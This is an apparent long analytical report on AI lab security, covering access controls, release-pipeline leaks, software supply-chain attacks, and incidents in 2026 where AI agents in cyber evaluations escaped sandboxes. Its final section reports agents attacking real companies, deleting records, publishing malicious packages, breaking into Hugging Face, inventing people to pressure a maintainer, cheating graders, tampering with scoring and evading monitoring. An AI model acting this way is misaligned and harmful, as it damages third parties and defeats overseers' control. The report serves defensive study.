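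Compartments hinder research because a team that can't see its neighbour's results may repeat a failed experiment or miss a useful trick. *Reflections on OpenAI* describes a bottom-up culture in which unrelated teams often converged on similar ideas. A laboratory that separates its teams loses the chance to notice this overlap. Grading documents by sensitivity also fails when people label everything top secret to be safe, or label a document correctly and then discuss its contents in an open chat channel.

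### Replacing standing access with access per task

Once the company knows what is in the top grade, it can remove standing access to it. Suppose 400 people have constant access to a store of model weights. A week has 168 hours, so their accounts create 400 × 168 = 67,200 person-hours of exposure. If only 40 people need the store in a given week, for two hours each, and the company limits access to those hours, the exposure falls to 80 person-hours, a reduction by a factor of 840.

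| People with access | Hours each per week | Person-hours of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 168 | 67,200 |
| 40 | 168 | 6,720 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 |

In this invented example, most of the gain comes from shortening access, which reduces exposure 84-fold, while cutting the number of people reduces it tenfold. Exposure is a fair guide to the probability of theft, though not the same thing, when the danger is an intruder trying a stolen account at a random time. These limits hinder an intruder much less if they can stay hidden until the owner gets access or can request access in the owner's name. Requesting access should therefore require a fresh sign-in, preferably with a physical security key.

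Someone who needs access states the task, receives permission for only the files the task requires, and loses that permission automatically after a set time. An agent should have its own identity, with less access than the employee who starts it. The working environment can be temporary too. OpenAI describes giving Codex a fully isolated copy of an application for a task, with its own logs, and deleting the copy afterwards.

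Researchers have to wait for access, and the wait is worst when an experiment breaks at night and the person who approves requests is asleep. Temporary access is also harder to manage for long agent runs. OpenAI regularly sees Codex work on one task for more than six hours, so a credential that lasts an hour would need renewing several times. If a program renews it automatically without checking that the task is still running, the company has in effect recreated standing access. The other common failure is that someone creates an emergency account for an outage and nobody deletes it.

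### Requiring a second person

Some actions are too dangerous for one person to carry out alone, such as copying weights out of their store, changing who has access to them or switching off the logs. A second qualified person should have to approve each of these actions before it happens. One stolen account is then not enough, and an insider has to deceive or recruit a colleague.

Two-person approval takes a lot of time per action, because the approver has to stop working and understand the request. People who approve thirty legitimate requests a week will probably approve the next one without reading it, so the list of actions that require approval should stay short. The two people also have to be independent in practice. If one administrator can reset the other's password, they could log in as the other and approve their own requests.

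Codex reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI, which probably helps catch mistakes. But as a second reviewer, it adds little protection against sabotage if the same model also wrote the change, or if an intruder can influence both the writing and the reviewing agent. A person still needs to approve merges of sensitive code.

### Limiting what leaves, and recording what happens

An intruder who can read the weights still has to transfer them out of the company's network. The company can block outbound traffic from the relevant computers except to a short list of destinations, and cap the transfer speed. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days to transfer, while a five-megabyte research document would take five seconds. Outbound limits therefore protect weights well but research insights poorly, and they don't stop someone from photographing a screen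 or recording a meeting.

Researchers will notice limits on outbound connections because they constantly download software packages and datasets, and each new source needs approval. Exceptions accumulate until the list of permitted destinations is no longer short. Some of these destinations, such as code-hosting or chat services, can also receive stolen files. Where limits are enforced also matters. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic had limits on outbound bandwidth by February 2026 but enforced them in the network, whereas RAND's fourth security level requires enforcement in hardware.

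Logs should record who read what and when, and whether a person or an agent did it. If an agent uses an employee's identity, an investigator can't tell which of them did the reading. Storing the logs costs little compared with the staff time needed to follow up alerts. Some employees will resent having their searches recorded.

A log nobody acts on helps only with the investigation afterwards. Prosecutors could quote the questions Alfozan allegedly asked an internal tool, so someone had logged them, but OpenAI's staff found the recorder in the room itself. In the Cathedral case, monitoring raised an alarm before the report arrived, but the agents had reached salaries and meeting transcripts by the time Anthropic closed the access. For the top grade, an alert should suspend access before anyone investigates.

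### Withdrawing access

Permission should end with the task, the project, the contract or the job. This control disrupts researchers least, since it takes away only access they no longer need. It usually fails because the offboarding procedure covers an employee's main account but not contractors, agents' tokens or the apps the employee connected. People who change teams also tend to keep their old permissions.

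Closing a departing employee's accounts doesn't recover what they have already taken. In a July 2026 lawsuit, Apple alleges that an engineer who joined OpenAI's hardware division never returned his Apple laptop, and that a friend at Apple kept sharing internal information with him (Fortune, 2026). Equipment checks and remote deletion are the controls for an unreturned laptop. If the friend did share information, changing the engineer's permissions could not have stopped it, because the friend's access was still valid.

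### Anthropic's hardening from April 2026

Anthropic has published the fullest recent list of such measures by a developer. In early April 2026, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos had become a target worth a well-resourced attacker's effort, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that the existing access and monitoring methods were not built for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists six results of the work, for which the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy:

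- fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default
- internal services that verify each other's identity before they communicate
- the retirement of old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services
- tighter isolation around the environments in which its workloads run
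- more monitoring of individual machines, so that unexpected behaviour shows up as it happens.

The company also automatically reviews infrastructure code changes before merging them, and it puts its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or behind classifiers that check their actions.

These are sensible choices, and most of them change practice using technology that already existed. But the list contains no numbers, so if 400 accounts had standing access to the weights in March, an outsider can't tell whether 300 or 30 had it by the summer. Cathedral's intrusion in the autumn is the closest to an independent test, and it gives mixed evidence. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach code or weights, which could be because the hardening worked or because Cathedral stopped early, as it says it did. The business software and Slack were evidently easier to reach, and their security may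 well have been the binding constraint on protecting Anthropic's research insights.

### The approved insider

All these controls depend on people using their access for the stated purpose. In the weight-store example, exposure to a stolen account fell by a factor of 840, but the number of employees who could betray the company fell only by a factor of 10, from 400 to 40. A disloyal employee can also choose when to ask for access, and two hours is enough time to read and memorise a design document. If the task is real, neither the approver nor anyone reading the log will see anything unusual.

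Requiring a second person's involvement and limiting outbound data still make it hard for one insider to take the weights. Insights are much harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add an insider-threat programme, an organised effort to notice and investigate worrying behaviour, at the third of their security levels for insights. At the top two levels, they call for vetting to government standards, isolated facilities, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without government help, and the threat from states is the main reason to consider it.

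Such restrictions would change working life at a laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and, they hope, leads to breakthroughs. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests asking staff which restrictions they could accept before designing the controls. This seems wise, partly because researchers who resign over the new rules take the insights with them.

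## Securing the path from source code to public release

Access controls keep code and documents inside a company, but every release deliberately sends some material out. If that material includes an internal file, anyone who downloads the release can read it without breaking in. An attacker who can tamper with a release can reach everyone who installs it, which is usually far more valuable to the attacker than one employee's account.

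### From source to update

A release pipeline is the series of automated steps that turns source code into a published product. Most pipelines have seven steps, and each is vulnerable to a different error or attack.

1. Source. Engineers merge their changes. Somebody with a stolen account could merge a malicious one, so a second person should review each change.
2. Dependencies. The pipeline downloads packages of code that outsiders wrote, often hundreds of them. Any of these may have turned malicious since the last release. The check is to name exact versions and refuse very new ones.
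3. Build. A build machine converts the source into a program and tests it. Malicious code running there can alter the program or steal the machine's credentials. Using a fresh, isolated machine for each build, with as few credentials as possible, limits both.
4. Package. A tool collects the files that users will receive, and it may pick up internal ones too. A list of permitted files stops this.
5. Signature. The company signs the package with a secret key so that users' computers can recognise it as genuine. A thief with the key could sign malware in the company's name, so the key belongs in a separate signing service, away from the source code and the build machine.
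6. Publication. The pipeline uploads the package to a registry, a public library of software such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Anyone with the publishing credential can do the same, so only a job that does nothing else should have it.
7. Update. Users' computers install the new version, often automatically. A bad release can reach most of them within hours unless the company starts with a small group.

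### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou announced that anyone could get the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through version 2.1.88 of the company's npm package. Anthropic distributes the program in minified form, which means a tool has removed the comments, shortened the names and compacted the code, so computers can run it easily but people struggle to read it. A source map is a debugging file that links each piece of minified code to the original line, which engineers need for tracing crashes but users don't.

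Claude Code runs on Bun, which creates source maps unless a developer turns them off, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*. Claude Code's npm package included a 59.8 MB source map, which VentureBeat (2026) attributes to a missing line in the file that tells npm what to leave out. The map pointed to a zip archive in Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download without signing in. The archive held more than 512,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 files, with the original names and comments.

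The stray source map and the open archive were therefore two separate failures. Locking the archive alone might not have protected the code, because source maps can also contain the full original source, and this one was large enough to hold it.

Anthropic said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and the archive did not contain the model's weights. The readable code is much easier for competitors to study, though some developers quoted by InfoQ thought the reaction was overdone because a determined competitor could already study the minified code that had always been in the package. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the code also showed dozens of features Anthropic had built but not released. Anthropic's loss of product plans and engineering know-how was moderate, and far less serious than a theft of weights would have been.

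A similar leak happened in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code and Anthropic took the software down, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). Axios and VentureBeat count the 2026 leak as the second, while InfoQ says it was reportedly the third. Either way, Anthropic had more than a year's warning about this kind of mistake.

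Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, told Nolan that someone appeared to have skipped the normal release safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them, and called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error". No public evidence settles the disagreement. If Paz is right, Anthropic had adequate checks and needed to make them impossible to skip. Anthropic's account is arguably more worrying, because it would mean that the checks ran normally and let the file through, so any earlier release could have leaked in the same way.

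The proposed remedies also differ. Cutover's *What the Claude Code leak can teach us about automation* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said "a manual deploy step" should have been better automated. VentureBeat says no person reviewed the package between build and publication, and recommends adding such a review. For a stray file, Cherny's remedy seems better, because software checks a list of files the same way on every release, while a tired engineer becomes less careful. InfoQ mentions three ways to catch the map: excluding all files of that type, listing the files that may go in, or doing a trial run that prints the package's contents. All three existed at the time and took very little effort, so this was a failure of operational practice.

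### Files that start out public

Five days before the Claude Code leak, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) described another exposure at Anthropic. The company's content management system, which stores material for its website, made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge security researcher who examined the system for Fortune, found close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on its site. Anyone with some technical knowledge could query the system for its contents without logging in.

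Most of the files seem to have been unused images and banners, but they also included a draft announcement of the then-unreleased Claude Mythos and plans for a private retreat for chief executives. Anthropic cut off access after Fortune called, and again blamed human error.

In both leaks, an unsafe default meant that somebody had to remember an extra step. Grok Build's preselected sharing option had the same weakness. Staff who remember to mark files private 99 times out of 100 will still expose 30 of every 3,000 files, and there is no visible sign of the mistake until an outsider finds one. If files are private by default, forgetting to make one public leaves a picture missing from a web page, which someone will soon notice and fix.

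Automatic checks would have helped less here than with Claude Code. A program can easily recognise a source map, but it can't reliably tell a confidential draft from a finished blog post, since both are ordinary text meant for the same website. Changing the default is therefore the better fix for website material.

### Malicious packages reach OpenAI

On the day of the Claude Code leak, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a popular library for making web requests. CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI* reports that two affected packages had nearly 100 million weekly downloads and that Microsoft attributed the attack to a North Korean group. Claude Code depends on Axios, so people who installed Claude Code through npm during a three-hour window may have received the malware.

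OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that the automated job that signs its Mac apps downloaded and ran a compromised version of Axios. The job had access to the signing certificate, which lets a Mac recognise software as OpenAI's. OpenAI thought the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of the order of events in the job, but replaced it anyway. OpenAI traced the incident to two settings. The job referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label that the component's owner can move to different code, and it set no minimum age for new packages.

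The next attack came through TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. TanStack's *Postmortem* describes it step by step. On 11 May, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy of it. An automated job ran the proposed code, before anyone had approved it, to measure how it would affect the size of TanStack's packages. The job's author had tried to limit the job to read-only access, but it could still write to a cache, a store of downloaded files that different jobs share to save time. The malicious code saved a poisoned 1.1 GB entry there, under the exact name the release job would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker removed the changes from the proposal, so that it appeared to change nothing, and closed it.

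Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code. TanStack used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived token from the release job instead of a permanent password. The malware read the token from the machine's memory and uploaded packages directly to npm. Within six minutes, two release jobs had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. TanStack's own publishing step never ran because the malware had broken the tests.

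Once a developer installed one of these packages, the malware collected passwords and keys, then tried to infect any other packages the developer maintained. VentureBeat reports that the malware spread to more than 160 packages within hours and affected the AI company Mistral.

TanStack says the attack needed all three flaws: running a stranger's code, sharing the cache and leaving the token accessible. Fixing any one would have stopped the attack, so the easiest to fix was the binding constraint. That was probably the job that ran strangers' code, which TanStack rewrote the same day. A researcher had documented the cache technique in 2024. GitHub, which runs the build service, could also protect every project by redesigning the cache, but TanStack had no control over that.

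At OpenAI, the malware infected two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware reached some of the internal code repositories those employees could access and stole "limited credential material". The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. The company found no evidence that the attacker had accessed customer data, altered OpenAI's software or misused the certificates. It isolated the devices, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the deployment of new code.

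Replacing the certificates was slow because cancelling the old Mac certificate at once could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. OpenAI stopped new apps from getting Apple's approval under that certificate, re-signed its products and gave Mac users until 12 June to update. The deadline after the Axios attack had been 8 May, so Mac users had two security update deadlines five weeks apart.

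OpenAI began introducing a minimum package age and other protections after the Axios attack, but six weeks later the two devices still did not have them. OpenAI says these settings would have kept the malware off the devices. It also kept the certificates in the repositories and does not explain why. If it had kept them in a signing service, an infected laptop would not have put them at risk.

### What build provenance proves

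After attacks like these, security teams often ask for signed build provenance, a record of which source code a package came from and how a build service produced it. SLSA, a public framework for supply-chain security, grades these records. Its *Security levels* requires a provenance record at Level 1, which mainly helps against mistakes. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires the build service to be hardened against tampering during the build.

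If the signature is valid and the source is the expected one, a user knows that the package came out of the official process and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the code is safe. Even if an attacker controls the build machine, the service can accurately record that the official job produced the package.

According to VentureBeat, all 84 malicious TanStack versions had valid Level 3 provenance. Sonar explains that at Level 3, builds can't influence one another and the secrets that authenticate a build are inaccessible. But TanStack's shared cache let one job influence another, and the malware took a token from memory, so neither protection seems to have worked. A valid Level 3 record is therefore weak evidence of how a project has set up its jobs.

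Trusted publishing has a similar limit. It removes permanent passwords that someone could steal, but any code running in a job with permission to request a token can publish, as Appwrite points out. Researchers at Bloom Security also found a flaw in the feature that would have let an attacker take over more than 1,500 npm packages by registering GitHub repository names their maintainers had abandoned, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). GitHub, which owns npm, says it has fixed the flaw.

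Provenance works better against attackers who build their package somewhere else. In October 2026, someone published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many companies' AI models. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build records for the malicious container image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". An automated check against the expected name would have rejected the image, although a person could easily have missed the extra hyphen.

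When the build machine may be compromised, a company can build the same source on a second machine run by different administrators and compare the results. This takes extra work because many builds produce slightly different files each time, and it won't help if both machines download the same malicious dependency.

### A release checklist

A team that ships software often can run almost all of this automatically.

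1. List the files allowed into the package and reject everything else. Excluding source maps prevents a repeat of the last leak, while a list of permitted files also stops the next surprise. Some builds will fail because an engineer has added a legitimate file. The check becomes worthless if engineers get tired of this and let the pipeline generate the list from whatever it finds.
2. Compare the contents and size with the last release, and stop if anything has changed unexpectedly. This can catch an internal file in a permitted folder. The same comparison should run on what users download from the registry. TanStack's malicious packages contained a 2.3 MB file that was not on the declared list, but the attacker had skipped the packaging step, so a check there would have missed it.
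3. Scan for secrets in the package, the source code and the logs. The LiteLLM attacker apparently took engineers' access tokens from the logs of an internal system that was open to the internet. Scanners recognise common formats of keys and passwords but miss unusual ones, and they raise false alarms that somebody has to check.
4. Make new material private by default, including cloud storage and website drafts. Publishing then takes one deliberate step, which is a small price.
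5. Separate the right to build from the right to publish. The job that runs tests and outside code should have no publishing token. It should pass the finished package to a second job that runs none of that code, repeats the first two checks and then publishes. Without the repeated checks, malware in the first job could alter the package and let the second job publish it.
6. Delay new dependencies by at least a day, so that security firms have time to inspect them. Urgent security fixes need a quick exception, which someone should approve by name.
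7. Release to a few users first. If a million people use a program and 1% get the update on the first day, a malicious version found within three hours reaches at most 10,000 of them.

LiteLLM's October attack shows how the fifth and seventh checks can fail. After an earlier attack in March, the company had rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments, stronger gates and safer separation of releases, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In October, the attacker used one engineer's account to change the pipeline and start the release, a second to approve it and a third to delete the records. Using separate accounts for these steps gave little protection because the attacker had apparently found all their tokens in the same place. Approval should require a physical security key, and the logs should be stored where engineers can't delete them. The malicious version went out under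 both the "latest" and "main-stable" labels, so customers who had chosen the stable label for safety got it too.

The sixth check probably gives the most protection for the least effort. People downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions nearly 47,000 times in the about 40 minutes they were available in March, according to VentureBeat. One consequence was a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, in which attackers took four terabytes of data. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes a malicious release that researchers found in October from Tensorlake, which sells isolated environments for running AI agents. The malware ran when developers installed the package on their own machines, so those environments gave no protection.

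| Package, 2026 | How long the danger lasted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Available for about 40 minutes | VentureBeat |
| Axios, March | Available for about 3 hours | InfoQ |
| TanStack, May | Spotted in about 20 minutes, available for hours | TanStack |
| Tensorlake, October | Spotted in about 11 minutes | Mishcon de Reya |
| LiteLLM, October | Available on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes | Help Net Security |

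A one-day delay would probably have protected users from all five attacks, including the one Microsoft attributes to North Korea. Some state groups evidently exploit the same weaknesses as criminals, and ordinary practice can stop those attacks. But the table includes only attacks that somebody caught quickly. TanStack considers itself lucky that the malware broke its tests, since a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for hours longer. An attacker targeting a particular developer could also write malware that does nothing for a month.

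### What a rollback can't undo

Withdrawing a bad release stops new downloads, but registries don't always allow withdrawal. npm did not let TanStack withdraw most of the affected packages because other software depended on them, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to act.

Anthropic could effectively protect the code only before publication, because withdrawing a release does not remove copies people have already made. Anthropic removed version 2.1.88 from npm, but The Hacker News found a public copy of the source code on GitHub with 82,000 forks, which are further copies in other users' accounts. Criminals then offered fake copies of the leaked code that installed password-stealing malware. Releasing to a few users first would not have helped either, because a single download is enough to leak everything.

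A fast response to a malicious update can still prevent much of the damage. In the October LiteLLM attack, the security firm Wiz saw the attacker begin testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after taking them. Anyone who had installed the malicious version had about that long to cancel their credentials, and going back to the previous version would not have cancelled them. It is safer to disconnect the infected machine first and then cancel its credentials from a clean one. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Tensorlake malware could, under some conditions, wipe a victim's files when someone cancelled a stolen GitHub token.

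## Running risky models in test and training environments

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know what it can do, and measuring its hacking skill requires letting it attack something. Testers usually switch off the safeguard classifiers, the separate models that block prohibited inputs and actions, to see the model's full ability. Only the sandbox, the monitoring and the model's own behaviour then protect people outside the test.

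In July 2026, three organisations found that this protection had failed. In each case, agents trying to solve a hard hacking exercise reached the internet, but in different ways. One of Anthropic's partners had left a test network open by mistake. OpenAI's agents got out of a closed network through an unknown flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had given its agents internet access on purpose.

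### A network left open by mistake

Anthropic was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden text.

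Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. In four runs, it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later disclosed that the model had also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

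The earliest of these three attacks dated from April. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, only because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own, and found all three attacks the next day. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The review also missed some transcripts, which turned up in August and contained a fourth incident, from January. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task, and nobody noticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

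A similar accident involving OpenAI's models happened at Irregular. According to OpenAI (2026), the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain, and a model exploited the real website through a connection that should not have existed. One supplier's mistake therefore affected two competing developers, much as one low point in Varian's city wall exposes everyone behind it.

### A closed network with an unknown flaw

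OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use Artifactory, a service that fetched software packages from outside. They exploited flaws in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about, and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

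Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, in search of answers to their tasks. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several clusters. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

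OpenAI had several chances to stop this.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, responders found that somebody had administrator-level control of it. They blocked the flaw they knew about and rebuilt the service. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board.
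- On 7 July, the tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet the next day.
- On 19 July, another alert led to a proper investigation, and a day later OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

It took OpenAI 11 days to detect the agents' return to the internet, and nearly eight weeks had passed since the warning in May.

OpenAI attributes the attack to both the models' behaviour and missing safeguards. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in. Much of the attack was unnecessary. Most agents already had the right answer through cheating, but kept going because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had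 been monitoring the chains of thought of many of its other models, the written reasoning they produce as they work, but it didn't do so in these tests. It says its present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

### Internet access on purpose

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, although it thinks several cases came close to causing some.

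These figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), while the other five models did not in any of their 44 runs. However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and reused. This makes the comparison between models less reliable.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

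AISI says its own mistakes contributed. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, an error in the prompt made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed which networks were in and out of scope but didn't explain how agents were allowed to use the internet.

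### Which fix would have mattered most

| | Checking that the network is closed | Stronger isolation | A model that stops at real systems | Faster detection and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would have prevented it | Not needed | Would have prevented it | Would have limited it |
| OpenAI | Would probably have missed the flaw | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it | Would probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in |
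| AISI | Does not apply | Tighter limits on internet use might have prevented it | Would have prevented it | Would have limited it |

A better-behaved model would have prevented all three cases, but that doesn't settle whether model behaviour is the binding constraint. Under the marginal test, that depends on what the next unit of effort would achieve, which differs between the cases.

Anthropic's incidents required two failures, an open network and a model willing to attack what it found there. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first review, or about one in 23,500, ended in an attack on a real organisation. If better training had halved that rate, the expected number of attacks over the same number of runs would still have been three. A working network check would have brought it close to zero however the models behaved. The rate may have been much higher among runs that had an open connection,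 but this doesn't change the comparison.

An engineer can also test a network connection in minutes, while nobody yet knows how to make a model stop reliably. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is a big improvement, but the rate is still far too high to rely on the models to stop themselves. Practice was the binding constraint here. Anthropic itself believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

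OpenAI's case is harder to classify. The company had closed the direct route to the internet, and a configuration check wouldn't have found a flaw that nobody knew about, so the escape itself resulted mainly from a limit of the isolation technology. But OpenAI's design choices made such a flaw more useful to exploit. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential, and Artifactory had its own connection to the outside. A fixed collection of packages on a server with no outside connection would have been less convenient for researchers but much less useful to the agents.

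The response was a failure of practice. Stopping the run on 27 June would have delayed a test for OpenAI. On 5 July staff found the compromise and fixed the flaw they knew of, but a quick repair was not enough by itself, and the agents got out through another flaw about a day after the tests restarted. If the people deciding on the restart had known that agents were sharing discoveries, they would probably have kept the tests off for longer. Getting that information to them was probably the binding constraint on preventing the harm to Hugging Face, though isolation may well be the binding constraint for the next, more capable model.

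AISI's agents did not need a security flaw or unsecured access, so this case is the clearest evidence that model behaviour is a danger in its own right. But AISI's cyber ranges lacked the finer limits on network use that it already applied in all its other evaluations and is now adding there. A list of permitted websites would not have been enough, because the agent tried to plant its code on GitHub, which is also a source of tools. The limits would have to allow downloads from GitHub but block posting to it.

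In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Representative Casar (2026) complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The criticism seems fair, since Anthropic needed only a day once it looked. The January incident, which it disclosed after the letter, makes the delay look worse. Anthropic says it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reviews a random 1% of its runs and six runs have gone badly wrong, it has about a 6% chance of seeing even one of them.

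### How far the models are to blame

On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. By 31 August it had revised this view, describing a failure of operational security together with two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which Claude interpreted signs that it was on the real internet in ways that let it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company later admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

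The main evidence comes from re-running the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered clues. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, attacking significantly less often after researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run, and in July Anthropic cited that restraint as one reason for cautious optimism. The model kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so Anthropic now thinks the restraint may have been luck.

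OpenAI describes its case as an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Most of its remedies are operational. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation. It also monitors the chain of thought in all training and testing that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run. It is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

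Critics of this response think OpenAI is treating the symptoms of a problem that is not mostly prosaic. Large sets of tasks will always contain some impossible ones, and developers train models to persist because persistence is useful, so it isn't rare for a persistent model to be given an impossible task. The critics are more concerned that the models looked for ways to cheat and did so knowingly. Closing individual loopholes leaves that tendency in place, they argue, and an alignment plan that works only if staff make no ordinary mistakes will eventually fail.

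OpenAI's own findings give this objection some support. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure both became more common during training that contributed to the main model, and training sometimes rewarded them. But the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. The tendency therefore depends heavily on the setting, but it doesn't disappear. If a model compromises infrastructure in one run in ten, a hundredfold reduction still leaves about 100 incidents in 100,000 runs.

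The critics are probably right about what will matter most as models improve, but a developer that has to run a test next week cannot wait for a general solution to alignment. In the meantime, it can close off the test environment's network.

### When training tasks reward cheating

Model behaviour partly depends on operational practice too. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on automatically scored tasks called RL environments. If the scoring has a loophole, training rewards the model for exploiting it, which is known as reward hacking. For example, one of OpenAI's agents had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and earned a reward.

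To find out what such training can do, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. Researchers then tested the model in simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. Another language model generated the result of every action, so no real systems were at risk. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of third parties. It would also tamper with its own scoring, give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

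The before-and-after comparison makes it likely that the training caused the change. A copy trained for equally long on 80 sound environments would help separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of extra training. The proportion of flawed environments was also unusually high. All 80 had a known weakness, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over 10% of its production environments during a month-long freeze that began in April. A model may also act differently in a simulation run by another model than it would on a real network.

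The experiment therefore supports the claim that badly checked training tasks can produce dangerous behaviour, but it does not show that they caused the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic hypothesises that they were partly responsible. It later looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no definitive cause, and such reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning. That counts against the simple explanation that flawed tasks taught the model to deceive itself, though they could still have made it more reckless.

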